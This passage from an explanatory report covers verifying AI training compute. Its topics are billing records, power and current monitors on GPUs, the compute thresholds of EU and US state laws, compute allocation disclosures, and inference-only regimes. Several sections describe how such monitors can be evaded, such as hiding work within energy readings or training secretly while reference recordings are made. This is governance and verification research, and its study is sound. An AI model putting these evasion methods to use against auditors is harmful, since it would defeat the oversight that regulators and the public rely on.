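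Billing records are no help if the provider is part of the fraud, and they are weak evidence if the developer owns the machines, as Meta did. They are also useless to a customer who suspects the provider of overcharging, because the bill itself is in dispute. A developer could rent from several providers, or through other companies, so that no single set of records looked suspicious. Shavit considers a similar case, in which several companies each contribute a few chips to one forbidden run, and suggests that an international auditor treat all of their chips as a single pool. Doing this with billing records would mean combining the accounts of every large provider.

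### Measuring electricity instead of trusting records

Every operation uses energy, so an auditor could attach its own meter to the power supply and compare the reading with the declared work. But the energy per operation varies widely with the number format and the data, so very different amounts of computation can produce the same reading.

Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much undeclared work could go unnoticed on an Nvidia A100. They assumed that the auditor had a perfect meter and already knew that the declared work was done in the declared number format, the kind of assurance a training proof would give. In a test, they hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity without using more energy than an honest run could have. In theory, up to 116% could go unnoticed. The figure can exceed 100% because they measured capacity in the declared format, and hidden work can use a faster one.

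The limit falls to 5.9% only if the auditor repeats the declared work on its own hardware, knows the chip's clock speed, and assumes that the hidden work resembles one of two workloads the researchers measured. There is no deployable method yet for checking the clock speed independently. Kimpson and colleagues don't extend their limit from one chip to a whole data centre. If the 5.9% applied to a cluster the size of Meta's, it would allow about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of hidden work a year, three times the European threshold.

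An auditor may do better to check what kind of work the chips are doing rather than how much. In the example, the developer might claim that its second cluster only answers customers' questions. Kimpson's November 2026 study tested whether a GPU's supply current could expose training in such a case. Kimpson clamped a sensor around the power cables of one H200 GPU and recorded 23.4 hours of it idling, training or running a finished model (inference). Kimpson fitted a monitor only to recordings of the permitted work, idling and inference, and it flagged anything that looked different.

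The monitor detected at least 99.9% of five-second windows of training, even when Kimpson had disguised the training in any of five ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds. The episodes lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

These results depend on the reference recordings being complete and honest. When Kimpson left out the idle periods, the monitor raised an alarm almost continuously whenever the GPU was idle, which an auditor would notice. A corrupted recording is more dangerous. If the operator secretly trains a model while the auditor is making the reference recording, the monitor can come to treat training as normal. It then misses hidden training and raises no alarms on permitted work, so it appears to be working correctly.

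Kimpson therefore recommends that the auditor witness the recordings, spread them over several days, and regularly test the monitor with known training. This test isn't conclusive, because in some cases a corrupted monitor still recognised ordinary training but missed disguised training.

The study used one GPU and one model with 168 million parameters, about 2,400 times fewer than Llama 3.1 405B. A determined developer would adapt its disguises to the monitor, which the study didn't test. A cluster that serves many models to many customers would have a much wider range of normal behaviour, and the reference would have to include every type of permitted work. An alarm means only that the GPU did something undeclared, which may have nothing to do with AI. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during such unrelated work, so an auditor would have to investigate before accusing anyone.

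A monitor that learned from other people's examples of training would not need reference recordings, but it may not work reliably on a new system. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded 17 models on a single H200 during training and inference. Kimpson tried two classifiers they had published. One missed the best-disguised training completely, and the other detected it but also labelled all of the permitted prompt processing as training.

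Measuring the power use of a whole data centre would require fewer sensors, but the auditor would have to pick out one run from the combined signal of thousands of chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a method for detecting training from the regular rhythm of its steps. According to Kimpson, it detected training hidden among declared inference, but only in simulated power data. Nobody has yet shown that it works in a real data centre, where an operator could try to disguise that rhythm.

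## Who could require such an audit, and who could carry it out?

The EU's AI Act applies its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to a model's cumulative training compute, so the 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP that the developer in the earlier example added in secret would count along with the 9 × 10²⁴ it declared. But developers report this total themselves, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues attribute the reliance on self-reporting to the lack of any technical method for verifying training.

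### What the law asks for now

In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it. It must also keep technical documentation that includes the compute used. The Commission can request documents, appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. These powers would be useful for auditing a training run, but they exist for assessing compliance and risk. The Act doesn't mention cryptographic proofs, though a developer could presumably submit one to support its compute estimate.

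California, New York and Illinois set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53 also counts compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is over the European threshold and well under the three states' threshold. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, developers above the compute threshold whose revenue exceeds $500 million must publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic harms and a transparency report on each new model. Compute helps determine which developers must publish these documents, which cover risks rather than how the training went.

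Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the Illinois law, SB 315, closely follows the definitions and thresholds of SB 53 and of New York's amended RAISE Act. The main difference is the outside check:

| Law | Compute threshold | What the developer reports | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notification and technical documentation, including compute | The Commission, which can evaluate the model |
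| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Safety framework, transparency reports, serious incidents | No mandatory audit |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | Much the same as in California | No mandatory audit |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | Much the same as in California | An independent auditor every year, from January 2028 |

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as part of a shift from self-reporting to independent verification. However, the auditor mostly has to verify the company's safety work. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes audits of a model's risks and of the measures against them. An auditor could assess both without checking how much compute a training run used. Neither the auditor nor the developer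 may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days.

The law leaves some room for technical evidence, because the audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". If auditors came to accept replays or signed hardware records as good practice, a developer could offer them. There is no established standard yet for auditing a training run.

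Illinois legislators argued about who should be allowed to carry out AI audits. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, saw nothing in the bill to stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor. Later amendments clarified who qualifies and how to protect proprietary information, but the trade group TechNet still objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments about safety. The amount of compute used in a run is less subjective, and an auditor could check it more easily if the tools existed.

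The penalties are small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state-level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for a company that takes in only $500 million a year, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue.

A proof of compute would make the most difference for a company near a compute threshold, which has a reason to understate how much it used. The largest developers are so far above the threshold that their exact figure hardly matters. Demand for such proofs could shrink if lawmakers stop using compute to decide which developers to regulate. Anthropic proposed rules in June 2026 for developers that train with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like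 a Cold War playbook* notes that the company eventually wants to replace the compute threshold with one based on what models can do, since dangerous models will probably need less compute over time.

### Reporting by cloud providers

A law could instead require the cloud provider to report, since it knows how many chips each customer rents. The US Commerce Department proposed such a rule in January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers, much as banks do, and to report when any of those customers trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

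The duty to report training came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The Commerce Department had not issued a final rule by then. The duty to identify customers comes from a separate 2021 executive order, so the revocation didn't automatically end it, but its current status is unclear.

A provider could apply a rule like this by checking GPU-hours, as in the earlier billing example, without looking at its customers' work. A customer who rents fewer than about 28 million H100-hours can't have reached the American threshold on those machines in 16-bit arithmetic.

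The 2024 proposal covered only foreign customers, so it would have done little to help an auditor of an American developer. Any scheme of this type, like billing records, also depends on an honest provider and doesn't cover machines that developers own.

### Disclosing where all the compute went

A duty to report large runs doesn't cover what a company does with the rest of its chips. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide all their compute among uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers. Outside auditors would check that the chips they can see did the stated work, and that the company isn't using chips they can't see. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants frontier companies to slow down.

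Lifland argues that nearly any plan for slowing AI short of switching off the chips needs such disclosures, even if the plan's rules never mention compute. For example, a company that promises to wait two months before its researchers use a new model could keep the promise on the machines the auditor monitors and break it on the others.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, turn the idea into a procedure:

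1. The company logs every job with its GPU-hours, chip type, time and user. For research jobs, it also records the code and datasets.
2. It converts the hours on different chips to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and uses AI and human reviewers to decide which jobs helped to make models more capable.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and a description of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the "non-capabilities" category.
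4. A third-party auditor verifies the disclosure.

Under one proposal, companies would first publish how they divide their compute as part of the safety framework that California already requires, then move those figures to a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures. In the proposal's example, 64% of the compute goes to capabilities research, 19% goes to serving customers and 7% is idle.

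Dean and Larsen say the basic procedure is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under pressure to game it, for example by misclassifying research or moving it to outside machines. They argue that with additional measures, an audit could limit the error to about 6% even under significant pressure. That is an estimate for a system nobody has built, and in the blog version of the plan, posted a day later, they say they are not very confident in any given detail.

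An error of 6% could be tolerable in a slowdown but is much too large for a compute threshold. If it means 6% of the company's total compute, then for a developer with 100,000 H100s running at Meta's rate, about 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year would be in doubt, twice the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. The largest developers have many more chips. Larsen and Dean's goal is a cap on capabilities research, and they estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by about a year. Under the same assumption about the 6%, a company that reported 15% might be at 21%.

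Training audits and these disclosures could support each other. One entry in Dean and Larsen's sample log lists a research job of 96,000 GPU-hours with the program train.py and the dataset web-mix-v9. A replay or a training proof could show that the job ran that program on that dataset, which the log alone can't. The log, in turn, covers jobs that the developer would never volunteer to prove.

### Verify training, or allow only inference?

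Researchers disagree about whether to work on training audits yet. Lui notes that *AI 2040*, a plan for slowing AI development, recommends starting with an inference-only regime that bans all training on monitored chips, and adding verified training later.

The best argument for this order is that a ban is easier to check than a limit. Any training would break the ban, so the auditor wouldn't need to know how much took place or on which data. The technology is also closer to use. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes proving which model is running as technically tractable and commercially useful, since a developer can use the same evidence to detect insiders who tamper with its models. Anthropic suggests that its proofs of inference could help verify compliance with "AI pacing requirements".

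Having verification tools ready sooner could matter a great deal. David (in Somerville) (2026) says in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools aren't ready to deploy, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. With working inference checks, data centres could keep serving customers during the pause.

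A regime that can verify only inference has to forbid all training, including fine-tuning to correct a safety flaw, and governments may refuse to sign such an agreement. Lui warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into inference verification, but doesn't reject it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) and proposes slowing down instead. A government that agreed and wanted to limit training compute would need a way to check that developers stayed within the limits.

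Inference can also be part of AI research, because reinforcement learning depends on it and AI agents now do research for the companies that built them. Dean and Larsen therefore count internal inference as capabilities research whenever it serves that purpose. An auditor who knew only that a cluster was running an approved model could not tell whether the model was serving customers or being used to develop its successor.

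Training verification similarly misses improvements to algorithms. Lifland warns that if an agreement only delays training runs, companies will keep improving their algorithms in the meantime and could make a sudden leap once they are allowed to train again. Rivals could also steal the unused improvements.

Inference verification looks like the better first investment for a complete pause, as long as someone also accounts for the chips outside the scheme. It helps little in applying the laws described above, because they depend on how much training has already happened.

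### Who is building the tools

The organisations that evaluate frontier models today are possible auditors. *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the independent groups METR, Apollo and SecureBio. These organisations often have few resources and little insight into how developers make the models, and testing a finished model requires different skills from checking the record of a training run.

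Other organizations are doing the technical work. The University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, where Peigné-Lefebvre works, are trying to extend zero-knowledge proofs to the amount of compute used in training. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, is working on audits that reveal neither the developer's model nor the auditor's test questions. In May 2026, Amodo, Lucid Computing and the research institute RAND were hiring engineers to prototype verification systems.

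At the workshop, Baker, of RAND, outlined an approach that might not require new hardware in the data centre. The auditor could fill a chip's spare memory with random data and request results that depend on those data, with a short deadline. If the chip returns the correct results in time, it can't have had much room for an undeclared model. Getting the timing and the amount of memory right on real machines is difficult.

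The field is still small, and the same names keep coming up. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes "a small group of engineers". *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes an earlier workshop, initiated by the Future of Life Institute, that included Cankaya, who designed the network-tap system; Kulp, who studies the power signatures of chips; and Dean, who co-wrote the disclosure plan. A regulator that wanted auditors with no stake in the tools might struggle to find enough.

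No regulator could order an audit between rival states, so their governments would have to negotiate one. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. The think tank IFP recommends that the US use its existing AI talks with China to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes jointly develop the technical capacity. Those institutes may be the most plausible auditors for an international agreement, though each side would probably want its own experts to take part.

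### Has any company agreed?

No frontier developer or cloud provider appears to have agreed to an outside audit that checks a declared training run against technical evidence. The companies' promises so far are about broader oversight.

In September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

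Anthropic has gone further and, by Amodei's account, has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have roughly the same access as employees. He wants a law that would require all frontier companies to admit them. An evaluator could compare a declared run with internal logs, source code and cloud bills, which makes this the closest thing to a training audit that any developer has accepted. It also avoids having to prove facts about hidden files, because the evaluator may read some of them. The public, or a foreign government, would have to trust the evaluator's judgment and discretion.

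Amodei also committed to try a 14-day waiting period before Anthropic uses a new model to improve later ones. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) compares this with a six-week delay to a pretraining run, which it estimates would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if other research continued. An outsider couldn't confirm either step from a proof of a declared run, because both are promises not to do something for a while.

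### Evidence an auditor could request now

The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists four routes to verification: audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, hardware attestation, and whistleblower protection. An auditor could ask for some evidence of each kind today, though most of it depends on the developer's or provider's cooperation. The table omits a complete zero-knowledge proof of a frontier training run because nobody can produce one yet.

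| Evidence | What it would show | Whom the auditor must trust |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's compute estimate, with the number of active parameters and tokens | Whether the declared total fits the declared model and data | The developer |
| Hashes of the data, procedure and initial weights, published before the run | That the developer hasn't changed these files since | Nobody for the files' integrity; the developer for their use in the run |
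| Cloud bills and machine records | An upper limit on the compute used on the rented machines | The provider, and the developer's word that it used no other machines |
| Logs of all the company's computing jobs | How the company divided its known compute among different uses | The people who record and classify the jobs |
| Replay of randomly chosen steps | That the sampled steps match the record, within a margin for rounding | Whoever performs the replay and handles the weights and data |
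| Signed reports from protected chips | That machines loaded a particular program | The chip maker, and whoever guards the machines |
| Current or power measurements from selected chips | Signs of training on chips that should only run finished models | Whoever installs the sensors and supervises the reference recordings |
| A proof of inference, for supported models | That an answer came from the committed model, but not how the developer trained it | The cryptographic assumptions and the authors of the checking software |
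| A report by an embedded evaluator | Whether internal records and practices match the declaration | The evaluator, and the company's promise of full access |
| Testimony from a protected whistleblower | Possible undeclared runs or clusters that other records miss | The witness, until other evidence confirms the account |
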